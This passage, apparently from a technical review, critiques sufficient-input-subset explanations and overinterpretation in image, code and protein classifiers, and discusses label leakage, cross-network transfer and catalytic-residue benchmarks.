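Across 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, the selected pixels were concentrated along the borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. This is weaker evidence than the individual examples because Carter and colleagues used the faster gradient search, and on CIFAR-10 both that search and the tie-breaking rule affected where the pixels lay.

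### What does retraining on the subsets prove?

Carter and colleagues conclude from the retrained networks that the subsets reflect real regularities of the dataset, not simply the original networks' overconfidence on strange inputs. If a new network can learn from the chosen pixels and then classify unseen images reduced in the same way, the pixels must contain information about the class.

However, the information could lie in the choice of pixels rather than in the pixels themselves. Suppose an image has ten pixels, each black or white at random, and belongs to class A if the number of white pixels is even and class B if it is odd. Any two pixels picked at random reveal nothing about the class. But if a first network has learned the rule, a program can keep two white pixels whenever that network predicts A and two black ones whenever it predicts B. A second network can then classify nearly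 every image by learning that white means A, even though white pixels don't indicate class A in the original images.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) calls this label leakage and defines it formally. A selection method leaks if knowing that it chose certain features changes the probability of the label. As a precaution, Carter and colleagues ran the search on the class that the first network predicted rather than on the true class. This keeps the true label out of the selection, but the selection can still leak the first network's prediction, which is correct about 95 per cent of the time.

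The researchers' own results suggest that a small or meaningless-looking subset does show that a classifier is unsound. They also trained each kind of network on pixels chosen by the other kinds. The table gives the accuracy on test images reduced to pixels chosen in the same way.

| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on full images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
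| ResNet20 | 92.52 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |

The accuracy of a network trained on the selected pixels depends almost entirely on which network selected them. A ResNet20 reached 94.88 per cent with 5 per cent of the pixels, compared with 92.52 per cent with all of them. Carter and colleagues read these results as showing that the subsets are useful whatever the design of the network. But a network should not do better after losing 95 per cent of its input unless the selection itself provides information. The simplest explanation is that the new networks learned to recover the answer of the network that selected the pixels.

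Part of the leak may come from the pattern of visible pixels. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only masks that showed which pixels an attribution method had ranked highest, with no colours. The best masks gave almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for full images in the same set-up. Masks from backward selection are more scattered and may carry less information, but the same test would work on them.

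The selection can also leak information about the predicted class by hiding evidence against it. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". An explanation that leaves out "denies" could raise the patient's apparent risk of readmission from 55 to 80 per cent. Backward selection tends to remove evidence against the predicted class first, which would explain why the networks were more confident on 5 per cent of an image than on the whole image.

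Random pixels can't leak a prediction, so networks trained on them give a safer estimate of how much information a small subset carries. These networks reached 50 to 54 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, about five times the rate for guessing. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on a random 10 per cent of pixels ranked the right class first for 64.5 per cent of images, compared with 71.4 per cent for chosen pixels and 77.2 per cent for full images. Scattered pixels therefore carry a good deal of real information. Random pixels did slightly better than chosen ones at placing the right class among the top five (85.4 against 83.7 per cent), as one would expect if the chosen pixels mainly supported the first network's top choice, including when it was wrong.

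Jethani and colleagues recommend judging explanations with a single network trained on randomly masked inputs, which cannot have learned a link between the mask and the class. For CIFAR-10, one could test the networks trained on random pixels with the chosen pixels instead. If accuracy rose far above 50 per cent, the colours themselves would contain information about the class, although some of the rise could still come from hiding evidence against it.

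### Subsets that work for only one network

Networks already trained on full images classified one another's subsets poorly. One ResNet18 classified its own 5 per cent subsets with 94.8 per cent accuracy. Accuracy on those same subsets was 25.8 per cent for another ResNet18 trained in the same way from a different random start, 27.5 per cent for a VGG16, and 29.2 per cent for a ResNet20. Carter and colleagues conclude that the data contains many different patterns that a network could learn to rely on, and does not determine which one the network will learn.

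The search could also be exploiting peculiarities of one network. There are more than 10^86 ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, and some of them may produce a confident answer by accident. A useful control would be to run backward selection for a wrong class, for example using the probability of "truck" for a photograph of a cat. If the search regularly found 51 pixels of a cat that were enough for "truck", finding 51 that are enough for "cat" would be little evidence of why the network recognised the cat.

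MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* quotes Carter as calling overinterpretation "a dataset problem", and suggests collecting images with uninformative backgrounds. The random-pixel results partly support him, because any network trained on these images could use such signals. The failed transfers suggest that the problem also depends on the individual network, and better data alone might not fix that part.

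### Is a larger subset better?

Within each network, subsets were smaller on average for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, at every threshold tested. The same was true on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images altered by noise, blur and other corruptions. This is surprising because the networks were less confident when they were wrong, and lower confidence should mean that fewer pixels can be removed before confidence falls below the threshold. An unusually small subset could therefore serve as a warning of an error. However, subset size also varied by predicted class, and errors may be more common in classes with small subsets, so one would first need to check that the difference holds within each class.

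Comparing subset sizes between networks is less reliable. Carter and colleagues recalibrated their networks by dividing all class scores by a constant, which makes the probabilities more realistic without changing the top class. After recalibration, VGG16's average subset grew from 2.2 to 8.3 per cent of the image, but only 23 images still reached the 0.99 threshold, down from 9,048. The two ResNets' subsets grew by about one percentage point or less and still looked meaningless.

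Averaging several networks also produced larger subsets. An ensemble of five ResNet18s reached 96.07 per cent accuracy, against 95.17 for one. Carter and colleagues regard the larger subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation, because people in their test did better when shown more pixels. But averaging can enlarge a subset without making it more meaningful. Suppose one network gives a class a score of 0.95 when pixels 1 and 2 are visible and 0.10 otherwise, and a second does the same for pixels 3 and 4. With only one pair visible, the average is 0.525, so reaching a threshold of 0.9 requires all four pixels. One pattern alone is no longer enough for the ensemble to choose the class, but the two patterns are no more meaningful than before.

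Input dropout, which hides a random 20 per cent of the pixels in both training and use, also enlarged the subsets. The table shows its effect on accuracy, in per cent. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs that other researchers collected in much the same way as the original test set.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C (corrupted) | CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52 → 91.02 | 69.44 → 75.46 | 83.98 → 81.88 |
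| ResNet18 | 95.17 → 94.15 | 75.08 → 80.35 | 88.89 → 86.28 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 → 91.09 | 74.14 → 80.43 | 86.23 → 81.00 |

Networks trained with missing pixels did better on corrupted images but worse on new images. Dropout evidently made them rely less on fine detail that noise or blur can destroy. It did not make them better at recognising objects in general, so a larger subset doesn't guarantee that a network is better at this either.

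### "Red" and "lin"

*Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) looked for overinterpretation in models that find code for a written query, summarise code, or detect duplicate bug reports. In one example, the search reduced the query "Read a text file line by line" to the fragments "red" and "lin", and the model still found the right code. Models trained on such subsets, or with 80 per cent of the text masked, mostly scored within 10 percentage points of models trained on complete text. Five experienced developers said they could not understand the masked queries, and none could match the remnant "L the ON" to the right code.

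The example is weaker evidence against the classifier than it looks, because "red" and "lin" are what is left of "read" and "line", the two words that Li and colleagues themselves consider the most informative in the query. The subset looks like nonsense because the search removed single letters. One of their remedies is to mask whole words, which makes the remaining text easier to read but doesn't prove that the model has started to use better evidence.

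Models such as BERT normally learn by predicting hidden words, then process complete text when used. Good performance after training with 80 per cent of words masked shows that models can still learn this way when most words are hidden, but it doesn't show that they can decide from a fifth of the input. The results of models trained on sufficient subsets may also reflect leakage, as with the image networks.

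### Small subsets in proteins

Small subsets are to be expected in proteins. Four amino acids at fixed positions allow 20^4 = 160,000 combinations, more than enough to give each of the 17,929 families its own. A network that only has to tell known families apart could in principle do so using very few amino acids from each sequence.

A classifier needs a longer pattern to reject unrelated proteins than to choose among known families. Suppose a database holds 150 million proteins, each with 300 places where a pattern could begin, and all amino acids are equally common and independent. A given four-letter pattern would appear about 280,000 times by chance, while a given twelve-letter pattern would almost certainly not appear at all. The protein networks had to assign every sequence to a known family, so their training did not penalize chance matches in unrelated proteins.

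A small subset may therefore reflect redundancy, if members of the family share many informative positions and any few of them are enough. It may reflect a curation artefact, if the letters are informative only because of where curators cut the domain, as the networks' greater reliance on the ends of the sequence might suggest. Or the network may have learned a fragile rule that happens to work on Pfam's sequences. The table shows the observations expected in each case.

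| Test | Redundancy | Curation artefact | Fragile rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the subset, keep the rest | Decision holds | Could go either way | Decision fails |
| Cut the domain ten amino acids further out | Little change | Subset moves, or decision fails | Little change |
| Fill the hidden positions with letters from another family | Probability falls | Probability may stay high | Probability stays high |

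The search already does the first test, since finding a second subset means the decision held without the first. Finding only one subset makes redundancy less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The zebrafish protein from the retraining comparison seems to contain at least two sets of usable evidence, but each network could use only one of them when the rest of the protein was hidden. A family can be highly redundant even if every network trained on it learns a fragile rule. An ensemble should help in that case.

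The third test is the most direct check for a fragile rule, but its inputs are artificial. A similar test without a mask would search a database of natural sequences for proteins from other families that contain the subset's letters at the same spacing, and for members of the right family that lack one or two of those letters. A network with a fragile rule would tend to accept the first group and reject the second.

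## How are newer protein models explained, and do the explanations find functional residues?

The networks that extend Pfam today take whole proteins as input, while those in the Google study labelled one pre-cut domain at a time. No one seems to have repeated that study on the newer networks, but researchers have tested other explanations of recent protein models against residues (single amino acids in a chain) with a known function. In the largest such comparison, attribution scores identified an enzyme's catalytic residues little better than chance. A model that selects residues as part of its prediction did much better, though the residues it selects are not sufficient subsets in the sense used so far.

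### From domains to whole proteins

Paysan-Lafosse and colleagues describe three versions of Pfam-N in three years. The first used an ensemble of deep CNNs like those in the Google study. These CNNs need sequences already cut to domain size, so the profile HMM software had to supply candidates from matches that had scored too low to be accepted.

The second version, ProtENN2, finds the domains itself. Ponamareva, Andreeva and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation of protein family relationships with deep learning*, describe it as an ensemble of 31 convolutional networks. Each network gives a probability for every family at every position, and the ensemble averages these probabilities. It calls a domain only where the family's probability is above 0.025 for at least 20 consecutive positions.

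InterPro-N followed in 2023. It is a transformer modelled on Maskformer, which divides images into labelled regions, and it is trained on all 13 databases in InterPro, EMBL-EBI's wider collection of protein classifications. According to InterPro's *Protein sequence viewer* documentation, the current version has been trained on the current release. The enzyme models below, like *ET-Pfam*, start from a protein language model.

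### Choosing an output and a mask

A SIS search needs a single number to compare with the threshold, but ProtENN2 produces 19,632 family probabilities at each position. One solution is to copy the rule for calling a domain. If p_i is the family's probability at position i, let

f(x) = max_t min(p_t, p_(t+1), …, p_(t+19)).

This is the lowest probability in the best stretch of 20 positions, so it exceeds 0.025 exactly when the network calls the family somewhere in the protein. Masked positions also receive probabilities, so a few visible letters could support a whole stretch. To explain where a domain starts and ends, one would instead take the minimum probability over all positions in the original call.

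A threshold of 0.025 is very low, and masking removes evidence for competing families, so the subsets could be tiny. Repeating the search at 0.9 would show how many more residues are needed for a confident prediction.

Explaining an InterPro-N prediction involves choosing which label to explain, because the same domain can have several. Blum, Andreeva and colleagues (2024), in *InterPro*, give the example of the CUB domain, which four member databases each describe with their own model. The network may need different amino acids to predict each of the four labels, even though they refer to the same domain.

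Ponamareva and colleagues suggest that ProtENN2, which takes whole proteins as input, could use a protein's other domains as evidence, so that a weak match to one domain becomes stronger when a domain that often occurs with it is also present. A sufficient subset that included letters outside the called domain would show that this context can help to support a call. The Google study could not show this because its sequences had already been cut into domains.

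ProtENN2 also requires reconsidering the mask, because it encodes each position as 21 numbers instead of 20. If the extra number stands for an unknown amino acid, it is an obvious choice of mask, but the network's output may be unpredictable if unknown amino acids were rare in the training data.

Protein language models such as ESM2 are trained to predict masked amino acids. This partly answers the objection that masked inputs are unlike the training data, but training normally masks a small share of a sequence, while a SIS search masks most of it. Masking a conserved amino acid also may not remove the information it carries, because a good language model can predict it from its neighbours. A subset may therefore be small because the model has filled in the rest.

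Finding out which amino acids are enough to fix the decision requires masking letters in the sequence and running the language model again each time. Running the model once and masking the residues' embeddings instead would take much less compute, but each embedding can contain information about the whole protein. Masking the embedding at position 50 therefore doesn't hide the amino acid there, because the embeddings of other positions still carry traces of it.

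### The cost of longer sequences

The database underlying Pfam 35.0 held 61.3 million proteins and 23.9 billion residues, an average of 390 residues per protein. The number of model runs in a backward sweep grows with the square of the protein's length. The work per run also grows, roughly in proportion to length for a convolutional network and up to the square of the length for a transformer, which compares every position with every other.

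| Length | Runs in one sweep | Total work, convolutional network | Total work, transformer (upper estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 10,440 | 1 | 1 |
| 390 | 76,245 | 20 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 333 | 2,312 |

The last two columns compare each length with a 144-residue domain on the same network. A sweep over an average protein with the full ProtENN2 ensemble takes about 2.4 million network runs, 31 times as many as with a single network.

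Searching only within the called domain brings the number of runs back down, but the subset is sufficient only when the rest of the protein is visible. Anyone with access to the network's parameters can also use the gradient version of the search. With blocks of ten residues, it needs about 39 gradient computations per network for an average protein, but it loses precision, as described earlier.

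### A search on peptides

There appears to be no published SIS analysis of a large protein language model. The closest work is a 2019 study of a small one in *DeepLigand*, by Zeng and Gifford, who co-invented SIS. DeepLigand predicts which peptides the immune system's class I MHC proteins will display on a cell's surface. Binding to the MHC protein is only one step in display. The cell must first cut the peptide out of a larger protein, using a protein complex called the proteasome, and transport it to the MHC protein.

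DeepLigand therefore combines a prediction of binding strength with a language model trained on displayed peptides. Zeng and Gifford tested what the language model contributed by training a version without the binding module. This version received no information about the MHC protein but still distinguished displayed peptides from others with high accuracy.

They ran SIS on this version for 10,000 displayed peptides of nine amino acids, with a threshold of 0.95. The mask was the average of the vectors that represent the 20 amino acids in the model's first layer. A full sweep takes only 45 runs at this length. The subsets clustered into six groups, in which positions 1, 2, 4 and 9 were the most important. The preferred amino acids, such as leucine, tyrosine, phenylalanine or valine at position 9, resembled the known pattern of proteasome cutting.

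Zeng and Gifford conclude that the language model learned about steps other than binding. The match doesn't prove this, because many class I MHC proteins also hold a peptide at position 2 and the last position. Displayed peptides have passed both the cutting and the binding step, so a model trained on them could learn binding preferences that many MHC types share, even if the type isn't part of its input. PoSHAP, Dickinson and Meyer's attribution method, recovered known binding patterns from networks trained on binding measurements. Running SIS on a network trained only on binding, with just the peptide masked, would show which preferences in the six groups are specific to display.

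### Two hundred mutations in the lac repressor

DeepFRI is a graph network that predicts a protein's functions from its sequence and a map of which residues touch in the folded structure. *DeepFRI Demystified* (Krishna, Simon and Kohli, 2025) applied three explanation methods to DeepFRI's predictions for 124 randomly chosen binding proteins that were not in the model's training set. It reports two of these proteins in detail.

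One is the lac repressor, which binds DNA to turn off a bacterium's genes for using lactose. GradCAM gave its highest scores to 13 of the 330 residues, mostly in short runs. These lie in a sheet that stabilises the fold but isn't directly involved in the protein's function. Krishna and colleagues replaced all 13 with dissimilar amino acids, but DeepFRI still predicted the same functions with the same confidence. Scrambling the whole sequence did change the prediction.

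They then mutated residues one at a time, keeping earlier mutations in place. When they followed the order of GradCAM scores, the prediction changed after 206 mutations. Choosing residues at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, changed it after about 75 mutations on average over 50 trials.

The prediction survived, so the 13 residues were not necessary, but they could still have been sufficient or part of a sufficient group. Redundant evidence could also explain why the random order needed fewer mutations to change the prediction. Suppose a protein has five separate groups of ten residues, and the prediction holds as long as one group is intact. Mutating the groups one after another leaves the last group intact until the 41st mutation, while mutating one residue in each group could end the prediction after five. High GradCAM scores tend to occur in runs of neighbouring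 residues, so mutating in ranked order may have destroyed one region at a time.

Krishna and colleagues suggest a related explanation: the network combines information over local neighbourhoods, and its prediction changes only when enough of these neighbourhoods change. The structure may also have helped preserve the prediction, since part of the input was undamaged if the contact map stayed the same while the letters changed. Searching for a second sufficient input subset could test for redundancy directly.

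The result for the other protein, ARF6, was more reassuring, because all three methods highlighted the P-loop, a stretch near the start of the chain that holds the phosphate groups of GTP. But the P-loop is also highly conserved, so this agreement has the same weakness as the haemoglobin and Kunitz results. In more than half of the proteins that Krishna and colleagues examined, DeepFRI prioritised residues that maintain the structure over those that carry out the function.

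### Scoring explanations on catalytic residues

Many studies judge explanations only by eye. In *XAI-Driven Deep Learning for Protein Sequence Functional Group Classification*, for example, Chakraborty and Bhargava (2025) found that the motifs important to their network were rich in amino acids common at catalytic and metal-binding sites. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the method finds the functional residues.

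Wang, Shi and Oliver (2025) provide such a measure in *BioBlobs*. They used the Mechanism and Catalytic Site Atlas, a database of residues that take part directly in enzyme reactions, which curators collect from the literature. They compared 14 methods on 74 enzymes that were not close relatives of the proteins used to train their own models. Each method ranked all the residues in an enzyme and scored higher the closer the catalytic residues were to the top.

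Suppose an enzyme has 300 residues, three of them catalytic, and a method ranks these 5th, 20th and 60th. The share of catalytic residues is then 0.20 in the top 5, 0.10 in the top 20 and 0.05 in the top 60, which averages about 0.117. Dividing by the share in the whole protein, 0.01, gives an enrichment of 11.7. The table shows the median enrichment over the 74 enzymes for most of the methods.

| Method | Median enrichment | 95% interval |
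|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier trained on catalytic residues | 28.5 | 23.9–34.7 |
| BioBlobs | 10.7 | 8.5–12.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder, total activity | 6.2 | 4.6–8.7 |
| ESM2 attention | 4.2 | 3.1–5.8 |
| ProtDETR, encoder attention | 3.2 | 2.4–4.1 |
| ProtDETR, decoder attention | 1.8 | 1.3–2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.4–2.2 |
| Gradient times input | 1.7 | 1.3–2.4 |
| How deeply the residue is buried | 1.7 | 1.5–2.0 |
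| ProteInfer, class activation map | 1.5 | 1.3–1.7 |
| DeepFRI, GradCAM | 1.4 | 1.2–1.9 |
| Random order | 1.4 | 1.2–1.5 |

Random order scores above 1 because catalytic residues are so few. If a protein has one catalytic residue among 300, that residue falls in the top 150 in half of random rankings, which gives an enrichment of at least 2. The attribution scores were therefore hardly better than chance, and no better than ranking residues by how deeply they are buried. GradCAM on DeepFRI did no better than random order.

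As in the DNA motif test, an explanation with a low score can still be right about the network, which may recognise a class of enzyme from conserved residues far from the active site. Wang and colleagues may also have put integrated gradients at a disadvantage by attributing the prediction to ESM2's embeddings rather than to the amino acids. Credit for a catalytic residue could then have gone to any position whose embedding contained information about it. The linear classifier's score shows that the embeddings contain enough information to find most catalytic residues.

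The ranking of methods also depends on the kind of site. In another test with ESM2 embeddings, integrated gradients had an average precision of 0.302 on conserved motifs from InterPro, compared with 0.228 for BioBlobs and 0.109 for random order. On catalytic active sites in the same test, BioBlobs scored 0.235 and integrated gradients scored 0.083.

SIS was not among the 14 methods. One could include it by using its backward selection order as a ranking, though redundancy would probably lower its score.

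### Models that choose residues as they predict

BioBlobs builds the choice of residues into the model, which is trained on class labels alone. A small network scores every residue's embedding and picks a fixed number of seeds, eight in the catalytic test. The model then forms a blob around each seed from residues within a set distance in the folded protein, 12 ångströms in that test. Each of these residues gets a membership between 0 and 1, which depends on its distance from the seed and on how well the two embeddings match. The model averages the embeddings in each blob, weights the blobs by importance, and predicts the enzyme's class from the result.

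A penalty keeps the blobs small. For a blob with n candidates and memberships m_1, …, m_n, it is

(1/n) · (Σ m_i)² / Σ m_i².

The penalty is 1 if all n candidates belong equally and 1/n if only one does. Multiplying it by n gives the effective number of residues, so two full members among ten candidates count as 2. In the catalytic test, the blobs contained 4 per cent of all residues but 48 per cent of the catalytic ones.

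Wang and colleagues describe their goal as a "minimal set of residues sufficient for function prediction", which sounds like a sufficient input subset. But BioBlobs discards the embeddings outside the blobs instead of masking the amino acids, and the language model computes the embeddings it keeps from the whole sequence. On a task that sorts proteins by the structure of entire domains, a stronger penalty shrank the average blob from about 15 residues to 1.3 with almost no loss of accuracy. A few amino acids might identify some families by themselves, but more likely their embeddings describe much of the surrounding protein. Masking every amino acid outside the blobs and running the language model again would show which explanation is right.

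*Interpretable Enzyme Function Prediction via Residue-Level Detection* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents ProtDETR, a model that detects enzyme functions in a protein much as image software detects objects in a picture. It has ten learned queries, each of which distributes its attention over the residues and predicts either one enzyme function or none. An enzyme with two functions can therefore have a separate attention map for each, whereas BioBlobs gives one set of importance scores for the whole protein.

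ProtDETR found 61 per cent of the known functions of 392 recently catalogued enzymes, while an earlier method, CLEAN, found 48 per cent with about the same precision. ProtDETR's attention was less successful at finding catalytic residues. The queries' own attention had an enrichment of only 1.8, the same as integrated gradients. Evidently, designing a model to select residues doesn't guarantee that it will select the functional ones.

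### Sparse autoencoders

Any one number in a residue's embedding may reflect several unrelated properties. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the embedding in a form that is easier to read. It approximates the original embedding h as a sum,

h ≈ a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + … + a_m d_m,

where each d_j is a fixed pattern learned from many proteins and a_j is its strength at this residue. There are many more patterns than numbers in h, but only a few may be active at once. Researchers then look at the residues where a pattern is active and describe what they have in common.

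In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder for ESMC-6B, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The autoencoder turns the model's 2,560 numbers for each residue into 16,384 features, of which 64 are active. GPT-5 wrote a description of each feature. Hu and colleagues kept the 64 strongest features for each whole protein and trained a linear classifier on them to sort 4,868 microbial enzymes into 161 classes.

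The classifier was right for 78.9 per cent of test proteins, and for 85.6 per cent when it also received the features' strengths. BLASTp, which copies the label of the most similar known sequence, was right for 80.5 per cent. Its errors include the 12.6 per cent of proteins for which it found no match. When it did find one, it was right about 92 per cent of the time. The features are therefore most useful for enzymes without a recognisable relative.

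The descriptions often make biological sense. The most informative feature for hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules using water, describes the geometry of a well-known catalytic site. But its mutual information with the enzyme class is only 0.025, about 3 to 5 per cent of the information needed to tell hydrolases from the rest. The classifier must therefore combine many features, and a list of the most informative ones doesn't show which combination decided a particular case.

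These results concern classification, not the location of functional residues. The BioBlobs comparison tested location using a smaller autoencoder for ESM2, which achieved an enrichment of 6.2, the highest of any method trained without labels. The comparison scored each residue by adding up the strengths of all its active features, whatever they represented. The result shows that catalytic residues tend to produce unusually strong activity, but not that any single feature identifies them.

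SIS could find the missing combination by masking features instead of amino acids. With 64 active features per protein, a sweep takes 2,080 runs of a linear classifier, which is very little compute. Switching a feature off is a natural mask because most features are off in any protein. The result would be a short list of described features that are enough for the classifier's decision, but it would not show which amino acids activated them.
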